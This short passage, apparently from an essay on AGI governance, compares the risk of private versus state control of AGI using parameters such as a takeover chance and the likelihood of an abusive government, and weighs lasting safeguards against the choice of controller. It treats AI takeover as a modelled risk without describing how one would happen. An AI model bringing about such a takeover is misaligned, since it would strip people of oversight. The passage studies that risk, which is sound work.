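Someone who sees the events of 2025 as ordinary politics might choose the first row, while someone who fully accepts V-Dem's account might choose the last. The dispute over measurement therefore affects which choice looks safer, as does the takeover chance. With r at 0.3, private control becomes safer if q_b is below 0.6, which is well within the uncertainty of the estimate.

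Lasting safeguards would reduce the risk in every row. If they cut the state risk under an abusive government from 50% to 30%, and also applied to any AGI the government seized, the total risk with r at 0.3 would fall by about 4 points under private control and 6 points under state control. Both reductions are much larger than the half-point difference between private and state control.
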